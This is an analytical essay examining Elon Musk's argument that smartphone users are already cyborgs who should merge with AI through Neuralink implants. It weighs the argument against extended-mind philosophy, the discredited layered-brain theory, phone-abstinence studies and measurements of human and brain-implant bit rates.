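# Elon Musk's argument that phone users are already cyborgs and should merge with AI

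## What Musk said and the argument it makes

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has said since 2016 that anyone with a phone or a computer is already a cyborg, part human and part machine. He describes a person as having three layers. The first is the limbic system, a loose name for brain structures involved in emotion, motivation and memory. The second is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which in his account does the thinking and planning. The third, which he calls the tertiary layer, is made up of phones, computers and online accounts. He says the weak point is the link between this layer and the brain, because people take in a great deal from a screen but send information back slowly, by tapping and talking. Musk wants brain implants to speed up this link so that people can merge with artificial intelligence (AI) and not fall behind it.

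He has a commercial interest in that conclusion because he co-founded Neuralink, which makes such implants. He also co-founded two AI companies, OpenAI in 2015 and later xAI.

### Neuralink and the brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface is a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. To read, electrodes in the cortex pick up the brief electrical pulses that nearby neurons fire, and software learns which patterns of firing go with which intended movements. After enough practice, a person who cannot move can steer a cursor by trying to move a hand. This is a long way from reading thoughts. *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, an April 2017 essay by Tim Urban on his blog Wait But Why, describes the decoding of that time as matching the noisy firing of a hundred or so neurons to simple commands. To write, the device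 sends a small current through an electrode, which makes neurons fire. Cochlear implants already do this for deaf people by turning sound into pulses on the auditory nerve.

Musk described Neuralink's device in 2018 as a chip with "a bunch of tiny wires" inside the skull. The Pioneer reported that the company showed the wires, which it calls threads, in July 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a first human study in May 2023, according to Fortune (2023). By August 2024 two people with spinal cord or neck injuries had the implant, and Musk hoped for ten by the end of that year, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. In the same interview, he said roughly 400 electrodes were supplying signals in the second patient and described a planned second product, Blindsight, which would send signals to the visual cortex of blind people.

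All of that is medical, but Musk's cyborg argument is about healthy people, and he was making it before Neuralink had anything to demonstrate.

### From house cats to symbiosis, 2016 to 2018

Musk's claim first drew wide attention in June 2016 at the Code Conference, a gathering of technology executives in California. Live Science's *Elon Musk Sees Brain-Computer Systems in Humans' Future* quotes him as saying there, "We're already a cyborg." He pointed to the partial copy of a person in their emails and social media, and to the "superpowers" a phone gives its owner. He added, according to TheJournal.ie, that a phone's owner has more power than the president of the United States had twenty years earlier.

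Musk wanted to go further because of AI. He argued that, at any rate of progress, machines would become so much more intelligent than people that even in his benign scenario people would be like pets. ScienceAlert quoted him as saying, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat." The remedy that seemed to him "maybe the best one" was a digital layer above the cortex, which would work with the cortex as the cortex already works with the limbic system. The obstacle, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016), was a limit on input and output: "We're I/O bound – particularly output bound." Output here means information going from a person to a machine, and input means the reverse.

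Musk borrowed the term "neural lace" for the device from the science-fiction novelist Iain M. Banks, who had imagined a mesh that grows into the brain. Musk suggested that a real one might go in through the jugular vein and reach the neurons through the blood vessels, which would avoid opening the skull. He did not yet say he was building one, but he told the audience, "If somebody doesn't do it, then I think I should do it."

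In that talk, Musk treats the digital layer both as something people already have, in their phones and accounts, and as something he proposes to add. By September 2016 he had settled on the first description. Altman (2016) interviewed him for the start-up investor Y Combinator in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, where Musk says that people have a "digital tertiary self" and lack only the bandwidth (the amount of information a link carries per unit of time) to use it properly. This change makes the proposal sound much milder, because improving the connection to an existing part of the mind seems less drastic than adding a new one.

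In the same interview, Musk gave his most ambitious account of what merging would achieve. At that point he mainly feared that a dictator, or whoever managed to steal it, would control a powerful AI, and he worried less about an AI with plans of its own. He told Altman that if everyone who wanted a fast link could have one, "we solve the control problem as well", because "we are the AI, collectively". Writers on AI risk generally use "control problem" to mean the difficulty of keeping a system that is more capable than its makers working toward the goals they chose. Musk conflates that with the question of which people hold the power. He called the whole picture "not prescriptive" and "hopefully predictive", though, and considered it the best of the alternatives he could think of.

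Musk brought the argument to the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, with a hedge: "to some degree" people were already cyborgs. Newsweek has his explanation of the word "tertiary", which simply counts the layers: the primal brain, then the thinking brain, then the digital self. The digital self even outlives the others, he said, since a dead person's emails and pictures remain online as a "digital ghost". (That is an odd point in favour of the layer being part of the person. Letters and diaries outlive people too.)

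In Dubai, Musk gave a new reason for merging with AI, which was to keep people useful. He said a high-bandwidth link to the brain might bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence that "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". Fortune, citing the broadcaster CNBC, printed the quote this way; ScienceAlert's version leaves out "maybe". Musk expected self-driving vehicles to put a large share of the workforce out of a job within about twenty years, and thought governments would have no choice but to pay everyone a basic income. He thought the harder problem would be how people find meaning if nobody needed their work, and he suggested merging as a way to keep them needed.

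Urban's essay, based on long conversations with Musk and the Neuralink team, followed in April and has the fullest early statement of the case. Musk's evidence for the cyborg claim is partly about feeling. He said young people find even a day without a phone painful, and told Urban, "If you leave your phone behind, it's like missing limb syndrome." The rest is about capability. One person with a laptop, he said, could out-calculate an Empire State Building full of people with calculators. But people operate all this power through what he called a "tiny straw", which he said had been getting narrower because people who once typed with ten fingers now typed with two thumbs. He said a direct neural interface should improve on that "by many orders of magnitude".

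Musk's second complaint in Wait But Why is about the quality of communication. Speech and writing force the brain to compress a concept into a few words, which the listener must then unpack, and much is lost on both sides. Musk thought two people with implants could send each other the concept uncompressed. He did not explain what an uncompressed concept would be or how one brain would make sense of another's, and later versions of the argument mostly drop this idea and focus on speed.

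By November 2018 Musk had replaced the comparison with pets with a harsher one. In a television interview that Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises, he said that when *Homo sapiens* became much cleverer than the other primates, they ended up in small pockets of the Earth or in zoos. He called this "one possible outcome for us". Neuralink's long-term aim was symbiosis with AI, and through it a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolise it. He guessed that the technology was about a decade away. He still used the phone as a reassuring example, and now added the watch.

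### The debate with Jack Ma

On 29 August 2019 Musk shared a stage in Shanghai with Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Boreham and Ding published a transcript, *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, for the local news site SHINE. Musk makes the cyborg claim early in the conversation, in nearly the same words as in Urban's account: "If you forget your phone, it's like a missing limb." He then says that the phone's bandwidth is very low, "especially input", and that typing with two thumbs has reduced it. He plainly means output, because he says immediately afterwards that video has increased input.

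Musk's ambition was more modest in Shanghai. Three years earlier, he had proposed that merged humans would collectively be the AI. Now he introduced Neuralink with the saying "if you can't beat them, join them" and asked, "Can we go along for the ride with AI?", implying that humans would be passengers with no control over the destination. Musk said that even a friendly AI would find people "too slow" and grow impatient, as if it were talking to a tree. Without a solution, he said, "we will be left behind", and there was not much time to find one.

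Ma disagreed. He said computers are clever tools that people made, and that competing with them makes no more sense than trying to outrun a car. Chess and Go, he said, are for people to play against each other, though he would happily watch two computers play. Earlier in the debate he had gone further, saying that humans could never create anything smarter than themselves and that machines could never control people, and Musk had answered, "I very much disagree with that."

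The remark about cars is the better of Ma's points. It doesn't dispute that AI will outpace people, only that they will be left behind as a result. Cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, and runners are no worse off. But a car's speed serves its driver, and Musk was talking about machines that would also be better than people at the driver's job. He told Ma that the last human job would probably be writing AI software, and that AI would eventually do that too. Calling AI a tool doesn't settle whether it will remain one in the way a car does, which is the point in dispute.

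Ma claimed that people cannot make something smarter than themselves, but offered little support except that he had never seen a computer invent a human being. Musk replied that humans were not the last step in evolution. When Ma asked for an example, Musk listed computers' victories over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Those examples did not persuade Ma, and they show only what he had already granted, that computers can be "clever" at particular things.

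Ma disagreed with Musk about the urgency. Nothing he said bears on whether a phone is like a limb, how slow typing is, or what an implant could do about it, so someone could agree with him entirely and still want a faster way to use a computer.

### Fridman's podcast in 2024

Five years later, Musk used most of the same wording on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. After going through the limbic system, the cortex and the "tertiary compute layer" of phones and laptops, he said, "So, you're actually already a cyborg." In 2019 he had described the AI as impatient. Now he said it would get "bored waiting for you to spit out a few words", again in the most benign scenario, and he again compared people to a tree. He added that a merged AI might still have a use for humans as a source of will or purpose.

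Musk had become more cautious about the timetable. He had told Ma that time was short, but he now said that Neuralink should first repair damage to the nervous system, because only a large benefit can justify the risk of a new device. Healthy people could get implants once thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. Enhancement could begin sooner in the patients, by giving them faster communication than other people have. "While we're in there, why not?" he said to Fridman. Treating patients first is medically sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument that people must keep up with AI, because the safety data will take years to collect however fast AI advances.

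### The argument as premises

Musk has never set the argument out in order. Put together from these occasions, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Phones, computers and online accounts already form a third layer of the person.
2. What limits that layer is slow output from the person to the machine.
3. AI will far outpace people, and they will be left behind even if it is benign.
4. Brain implants can raise output by orders of magnitude.
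5. A link that fast would keep people included in what AI does, and keep their aims in charge.

Therefore people should build such implants, and soon.

Premise 1 is the most memorable, and it makes the conclusion feel like a small step. Urban draws the inference openly when he writes that people are cyborgs and will go on being cyborgs, so "it probably makes sense to upgrade". Yet the conclusion hardly depends on premise 1; it depends instead on premises 2 to 5. Someone who regards a phone as a mere tool could still want the implant if slow output really is what will leave people behind and a faster link really would prevent it. It is also possible to accept that a phone is as much a part of its owner as a hand and still be satisfied with the phone as it is. Premise 5 combines two separate claims, that people would be included in what AI does and that they would have a say over it, and by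 2019 Musk himself was promising only the first.

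## Does a smartphone make its owner a cyborg?

A smartphone does not make its owner a cyborg by the word's original definition. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960) while working out how to alter people's bodies for life beyond the Earth. They meant an organism with added parts that extend its self-regulation, the automatic control of things such as heartbeat and temperature, so that it can cope with a new environment. Those parts had to work "without the benefit of consciousness", as the body's own controls do. Their example was a rat with a pump under its skin that injected chemicals slowly and steadily without the rat's attention. They wanted to spare astronauts from constantly checking and adjusting equipment to stay alive.

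A phone regulates nothing in its owner's body, and it is fair to say that people check their phones constantly. A pacemaker comes much closer to making its wearer a cyborg, because it monitors the heartbeat and corrects it with small electrical pulses without the wearer having to think about it. However, it restores a normal function and does not adapt the wearer to a new environment.

The word's meaning has since widened, and SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* counts people with prosthetic limbs as elementary medical cyborgs. Even this looser sense involves a machine joined to the body, so Musk must mean instead that the phone does part of the mind's work. Two philosophers had made a serious case for that kind of claim eighteen years before he made it at the Code Conference.

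### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a mind can include things outside the head. Their first example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but only about 100 on the screen, plus 200 to select the button, and players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant did the same rotation inside the skull, most people would call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason not to call the on-screen rotation thinking too, if the only difference is where it happens.

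Their better-known example is about memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers say that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believed that the address was in her memory. Otto uses his notebook just as habitually, so they reject the obvious reply that he believed only that the address was in the notebook.

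Clark's *Memento's Revenge* restates three conditions that a useful object must meet to qualify: the person reliably has it and typically uses it, can access its information easily, and trusts it automatically, believing what they find there about as readily as a clear memory. The 1998 paper also suggested that the person should have consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure about that condition.

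### Four things on a phone

A phone's contact list easily meets the conditions. Its owner has it nearly everywhere, can find a number in a couple of taps, and calls it without wondering whether it is right. The owner usually typed the number in, which satisfies even the doubtful condition about past endorsement.

Web search is a harder case. Clark says that mobile access to Google doesn't meet the trust condition, because people evaluate what they find there. In 1998 he and Chalmers allowed an exception for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", and such people are probably less unusual now. Someone who repeats the first answer on the screen without checking it meets the trust condition. But if trust were enough, this person would already believe everything a search could return, including pages they had never heard of. It seems more sensible to say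 that they learn the answer when they read it, which is a reason to keep the condition that a person must have endorsed the information in the past.

A social media feed is a poor match for Otto's notebook, although it is always available and takes no effort to open. Nobody goes to a feed to retrieve what they put in it, a company's software picks the posts, and the user may distrust half of them. However, Clark (2000), in *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, offers a looser criterion. He argues that the line between tool and user becomes flimsy once technologies "actively, automatically, and continually tailor themselves to us", and that such technologies will be less like tools and more like part of a person's mental apparatus. A feed does little besides tailor itself to its user, so it would seem to qualify, though Clark does not consider that it might tailor itself just to hold the person's attention.

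The case that matters most to Musk's argument is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking travel or answering email with little supervision. Clark and Chalmers think a person's beliefs might be partly embodied in a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. An agent that keeps its user's calendar and preferences could qualify on the same terms. But an agent also makes choices while its user is doing something else, whereas Otto's notebook changes nothing until Otto reads it and acts. If a secretary books the wrong flight, the mistake is the secretary's, however much the boss trusted them, because the conditions for sharing a belief don't determine who performed an action. Premise 1 is therefore less convincing for the kind of AI that Musk wants people to merge with than for address books.

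### The pencil and the mathematician

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think even the address book should not count as part of the mind. They open with a joke in which Clark, asked why the pencil thought that two and two make four, answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to conclude that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. The nerves that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle, but they are not part of it.

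They think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that cognition must involve "non-derived content", meaning that a brain state is about something without anybody having agreed that it should be. The ink in Otto's notebook refers to 53rd Street only because of conventions about letters and numerals. They also point out that human memory follows regularities, such as better recall for the beginning and end of a list, and see little chance of finding regularities that cover people together with all their notebooks, photo albums and gadgets.

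Clark replies that a mind needn't consist entirely of states with non-derived content. If Martians stored pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later, people would surely call it memory. As for the regularities, he suspects that processes inside the head differ from one another about as much as they differ from processes that use a notebook. In a later reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, he attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding.

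The charge of fallacy doesn't really apply to Otto's case, because Clark and Chalmers rely on more than closeness. They argue that his notebook does the job that Inga's memory does. Adams and Aizawa say that by Clark's reasoning a rock would become part of someone's memory if the person always carried it and trusted it, but a rock couldn't guide Otto to the museum. They have a stronger argument when they ask for an account of what makes any process cognitive, though they admit that psychology has no established one. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They listed computers and cell phones among devices that, unlike the brain, could not process language or recognise faces in varied conditions, and phones now do both. (Chalmers, in *The Mind Bleeds Into the World*, gives glasses that put names to faces as an example of AI becoming an extension of his mind.) Adams and Aizawa could still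 object that a phone may do these things in a very different way from a brain, but they can no longer argue that it can't do them.

Premise 1 is therefore a respectable position about some of what is on a phone. Musk states it as though it were an observation.

### Cyborgs without surgery

If Clark is right, phone users are cyborgs, as Musk claims, but so were people long before phones. Clark wrote in 2000 that he had no implants and did not wear glasses, yet was turning into a cyborg along with everyone else, "without the need for wires, surgery or bodily alterations". He traced the tendency back through printing and writing to speech and counting. His 2003 book, *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, makes the same claim. A review in First Things quotes him as saying that the mind has not been confined to the "biological skinbag" since people first spoke meaningful words. On this view, someone doing sums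 on a clay tablet was already a cyborg. The phone is one more tool in a long series, so owning one is little guide to whether people should get implants that join their brains to an AI.

A slow connection does not keep something out of the mind either. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain. She is less efficient than Inga, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Chalmers applied the point to his own phone in the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*. When friends joked that he should have his iPhone implanted, he answered that, if Clark was right, this would only "speed up the processing and free up my hands". The case for an implant then rests on bandwidth. Tetris gives one small reason to doubt that the gain would be large. Rotating a piece with the button is already about three times as fast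 as rotating it in the imagination, and an implant could save at most the 200 milliseconds spent selecting the button.

In *The Merge*, a 2026 profile for LIFE magazine, the journalist Ashlee Vance calls Noland Arbaugh "the closest thing we have to a cyborg", which suggests that Vance, unlike Musk, does not count everyone with a phone as one. Arbaugh has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, whose threads sit in his motor cortex, the area of the brain that controls movement. Before that, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth.

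Arbaugh has a machine in his body, so he is a cyborg in the everyday sense. He doesn't meet the 1960 definition, because the implant carries out his conscious intentions and doesn't regulate his body. Clark would presumably have counted him as a cyborg even before the implant, when he used the mouth stick. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the same profile describes a device for moving a cursor. Surgery gave him a far better way to use a computer, which is an enormous benefit for him but might not be for someone with working hands.

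### Layers that evolution never stacked

Musk describes a person as a stack, with emotion at the bottom, thought above it and the phone on top. This closely resembles an old theory of the brain. The neuroscientist Paul MacLean held that the human brain consists of three brains, which evolution added one after another: a reptilian one, an early mammalian one and a "neomammalian" one for planning, language and self-awareness. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* explains that MacLean thought each had its own intelligence, memory and even subjectivity. The astronomer Carl Sagan helped popularize the idea, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*.

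In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen describe a widespread misconception that evolution added newer brain structures over older ones and that the newer ones brought more complex mental abilities. They say introductory psychology textbooks still repeat this idea, though neurobiologists discredited it long ago. Anatomical evidence contradicts it. The basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to the reptilian part of the brain, already existed in the earliest jawed fish, according to Scientific American. Reptiles also have the same major brain subdivisions as other vertebrates, the ethologist Enrique Font writes in *Reptiles: Misunderstood, maligned and mistreated*, so mammals did not acquire a whole new layer.

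Musk could answer that he needs the layered brain only as a metaphor, which is true for most of his argument. Typing is slow however the brain evolved, and AI may outpace people either way. But the metaphor is less reassuring if the brain didn't evolve in layers. In 2016 he proposed that a digital layer would work with the cortex as the cortex already works with the limbic system, which suggests that evolution once added a cleverer layer to a simpler one and the two worked well together. If that never happened, there is no precedent. Even if it did, the parts of a brain grow together in one body and die with it, while a phone runs software that companies write for their own purposes.

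### Whom the third layer serves

Sam Altman, who interviewed Musk in 2016 and now runs OpenAI, also starts from the phone, but he emphasizes its control over people, while Musk emphasizes the superpowers it gives them. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, which has the same title as Vance's profile, Altman writes that people and machines began merging some years ago. "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when", he writes, while feeds determine how people feel and search engines determine what they think. He adds that the algorithms pursue the goals their creators set, in ways no single person understands anymore, and admits he has found them very hard to resist.

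Altman still thinks that a merge is probably the best outcome, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He writes that it could involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". By May 2026 his language was milder. The Nation (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people".

Altman's complaint is also relevant to the extended mind. Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he trusts it automatically, but that trust leaves him defenceless if somebody else edits it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe the altered entries, and they suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If a phone is a layer of its owner, then a company that adjusts a feed to sell more advertising is adjusting the owner.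 Premise 1 makes the layer sound like the owner's possession, but someone else controls parts of it.

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are better off with less mobile internet in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. They recruited 467 people who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could go online with a laptop. A randomly chosen group began at once while the rest carried on as usual for comparison, and then the groups swapped.

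In the group that began at once, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. Participants' well-being, mental health and performance on a test of sustained attention all improved, while the comparison group showed no such change until its own turn came. With both groups pooled, well-being improved by 0.45 standard deviations of people's individual changes, mental health by 0.56 and sustained attention by 0.23. Castelo and colleagues compare the attention gain to undoing ten years of age-related decline. They attribute part of the improvement to participants spending more time socialising in person, exercising and being in nature.

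The block was hard to keep up. Only 266 people set up the app, and 119 of them kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main analysis included people who did not comply, but it left out the third of participants who did not finish all the surveys, and they had started with worse mental health and attention. Participants also knew when they were blocked, which may have biased their reported feelings, though it is less likely to explain the attention scores.

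Mood in the blocked group kept rising over the two weeks. That looks more like breaking a habit than losing a limb, which is Musk's comparison for forgetting a phone, though he might take the poor compliance as support for it. The results don't refute Clark and Chalmers, who expect people to become less competent when they lose part of their extended mind. The trial tested attention, but not whether people could find their way around an unfamiliar town, and contact lists, the best candidates for extended memory, stayed on the phones throughout. The results do count against assuming that a closer connection to everything on a phone would be an improvement.

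Giving up the phone may not be best either. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment that randomly assigned people to spend a week without their phones, use them for an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Abstaining and cutting down both raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger and steadier among those who had cut down. Participants reported their own phone time, which people are notoriously bad at estimating.

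## How fast people send information, and whether an implant can raise the rate

Musk has given at least three estimates of human output. In 2017 he put thumb typing at about 10 bits per second and computers at a trillion. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people average less than 1 bit per second over a whole day. By September 2026 he was putting the human peak at about 100 bits per second, according to 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese news report. These estimates don't conflict, because the first is for thumb typing, the second is a daily average and the third is a peak.

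### From words to bits

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. English letters carry far less, because a reader can usually guess what comes next. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use an estimate of about 1 bit per character, which comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Counting five characters to a word, the conversion is:

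bits per second = words per minute × 5 ÷ 60

An advanced typist at 120 words per minute therefore sends 10 bits per second, and someone speaking at a comfortable 160 sends about 13. Someone typing 36 words per minute with two thumbs sends 3. Musk's figure of 10 for phone users is too high, since they would have to type as fast as the advanced typist to reach it. This partly supports premise 2, because typing with thumbs does slow people down. But dictating to the phone would raise the rate from 3 bits per second to 13 without surgery.

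Musk's 2024 calculation is rougher. He reasoned that people average less than one bit per second because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models work with) in a day. This treats a token as one bit, although a whole word carries about five. In 2007, Matthias Mehl and colleagues used audio recorders worn by nearly 400 students to estimate that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. That is 80,000 bits, or 0.93 bits per second, so Musk's answer is just within range, though a talkative person who also writes a lot of email would exceed one bit per second. A bigger problem is that a daily average is a poor measure of how fast the link can carry information. People are silent for most of the day because they are asleep, busy or have nothing to say, and an implant would not change that.

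Musk's comparison with computers also uses two different measures. His figure of a trillion bits per second includes all the data sent over a wire, however predictable. By that measure, a person talking on a standard digital phone line sends 64,000 bits of sound per second, although the words carry only 13 bits per second. An AI can produce text much faster than a person can, but the ratio of a trillion to 10 greatly exaggerates how much more information it has to communicate.

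### Whether the limit is in the fingers

Zheng and Meister object mainly that people think about as slowly as they type. They gathered measurements from nearly a century of experiments, games and contests, and most came out near 10 bits per second. They calculate the rate from how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

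The best evidence comes from tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so identifying the right one takes 65 bits. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and about 7 seconds solving. This suggests that the hands were not the bottleneck, since studying would then have been far quicker than solving. A champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards took in 18 bits per second. The rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at up to 45 and 50 bits per second, but these are at most half of Musk's 100.

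Many people feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express in real time. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They suggest that because people could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, they feel able to do them all at once, when they can only do them one at a time. Thinking is limited in the same way, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with his computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest he could just use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

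Zheng and Meister agree with Musk that machines will outpace people, but they don't think a higher-bandwidth link would help. They expect that people will have to keep out of places built for faster machines, as snails should keep off highways.

Still, their claim about implants is a prediction rather than a measurement. All of their tasks require the person to do something with their body, so that an experimenter can score it. The biomedical engineer Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, broadly agrees with them but allows that a faster stream of plans or meanings, which nobody has measured, might exist inside the head.

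### Movement and sight

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times (Zimmer 2024) that counting the unconscious signals that control movement would give a "vastly higher bit rate". In a 2025 reply to Zheng and Meister, he and Andrew Pruszynski argued that skilled movement carries more than 10 bits per second. However, he had told the Times that Zheng and Meister's case was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which matter most here because Musk wants people to tell a machine what they think.

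Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* puts a number on movement. Paradromics is a rival of Neuralink and sells the idea of high-data-rate implants. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each one ten positions and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log<sub>2</sub>(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This repeats the mistake of giving every letter 4.7 bits. The calculation assumes that all ten positions are equally likely at every moment, whatever the joint was doing a tenth of a second earlier. An elbow halfway through a throw can reach only some of those positions next, so the real figure must be much lower. Some of the remaining information, such as a speaker's tone and timing, does carry meaning, so 13 bits per second is probably too low for speech, but tone and timing are unlikely to raise the rate to a thousand.

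Paradromics has a better argument about patients. Someone who tells a robot arm to shoot a basketball gets the shot made but doesn't get to play, and a person who wants to move again needs far more than 10 bits per second of control. That is a good reason to build better implants, but it doesn't support Musk's case for healthy people, who can already move. In another post, Paradromics concedes that the mind's slowness compared with the body seems to undermine stories that "assume humans are I/O-limited" and promise transcendence through implants.

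The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised a similar problem about input in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that the eyes already take in data far faster than the brain can make sense of it, so adding more would do little unless the rest of the brain improved as well. Zheng and Meister's figures support his point. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve carries perhaps 100 million bits per second to the brain, and a typist copying a manuscript uses 10 of them.

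Musk mostly complains about output, so he can accept this. But he also wants people to send thoughts to each other, and he told Fridman that the listener would need an implant too, or they "won't be able to absorb the signals fast enough". That assumes an implant would speed up absorption, which Bostrom doubts. Listeners can evidently follow speech faster than most people talk. Musk plays podcasts at up to double speed, which at 320 words per minute would be about 27 bits per second. But the possible gain is perhaps two or three times, rather than a thousand.

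### Squeezing ideas into words

Musk could answer that speech and writing force people to compress their ideas, as he has long complained. He told Fridman that this compression takes up much of the brain's computation. If a higher-bandwidth link could carry ideas uncompressed, measurements of typing and talking would be a poor guide to its speed.

He then weakened his own case by saying that compression may be helpful because it forces people to "distill what is most essential". With more bandwidth, he expects communication to become "far more verbose", just as a phone app that only displays a greeting now takes up several megabytes. He added that people prefer the bigger computer anyway. The analogy is fair, but it means that the bit rate could rise enormously while people said little more than before. He also pointed out that a meme conveys a lot in a few symbols when the audience already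 knows the template. An AI that knows its user well could similarly understand short instructions sent over the existing slow link.

The brain also probably doesn't hold finished concepts that a faster connection could simply transmit. People often find out what they think by trying to put it into words. Jiang distinguishes the signals an implant can record from what software can decode, and both from what a person means to express. The brain may prepare a word that is only one of several candidates, or plan a movement and then cancel it. Software could decode either, but the person still has to choose what to express, and choosing takes time. An AI might still learn something useful from signals of surprise or annoyance that a person never puts into words, but the person wouldn't be deliberately sending information any faster.

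### How Neuralink keeps score

Neuralink tests cursor control with a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the player has to click it. The standard score is:

bits per second = log<sub>2</sub>(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. On a 30-by-30 grid, N is 900, and each net correct click is worth about 9.8 bits. A player who makes 52 correct clicks and 3 wrong ones in a minute has 49 net correct clicks and scores 8.0 bits per second.

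ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, reached about 8 bits per second and later 9.51, the second score with only 15% of his electrodes working. Musk called Arbaugh's result twice the world record. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* questions which record he meant, since Stanford researchers had reported up to 3.7 bits per second in 2017. In the transcript, Musk puts Arbaugh's rate at "a bit per second", but he probably said "eight bits", which would be about twice 3.7.

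In January 2026 Neuralink reported that a later participant, Nick, had passed 10 bits per second within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That is a wonderful result for someone who cannot move their hands. Able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse, so the best implant users are roughly level with them, still well short of an improvement by orders of magnitude. If the score rose in proportion to the number of working electrodes, Arbaugh's 9.51 on 15% of them would imply more than 60 on a full set, but no such score has appeared.

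A cursor score of 10 bits per second is also less of an achievement than typing at 10 bits per second. The computer tells the player which square to click, so the score measures aim rather than how fast the player can express ideas. If the same player made 49 correct clicks a minute on an on-screen keyboard, they would type about 10 words per minute, or 0.8 bits per second of English. Bigger keys and word prediction would speed up the typing.

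### Speech implants

Typing and speech give a fairer comparison. Tesla North puts Neuralink's typing speed at 40 words per minute and its target at 140. In the academic BrainGate trial, a participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words per minute by trying to move their fingers, with errors in 1.6% of words, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

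Implants that decode attempted speech are faster. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, had reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8%. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that this is one person's result, that the study, which will enrol about six people, is mainly about safety, and that Neuralink did not describe the task. The task matters because it is easier to score well when reciting sentences from a screen than in conversation.

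Other researchers reached this speed before Neuralink. 江流川 (2026) notes in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words per minute in 2023. A Stanford team reached 62 that year, though it got almost a quarter of the words wrong.

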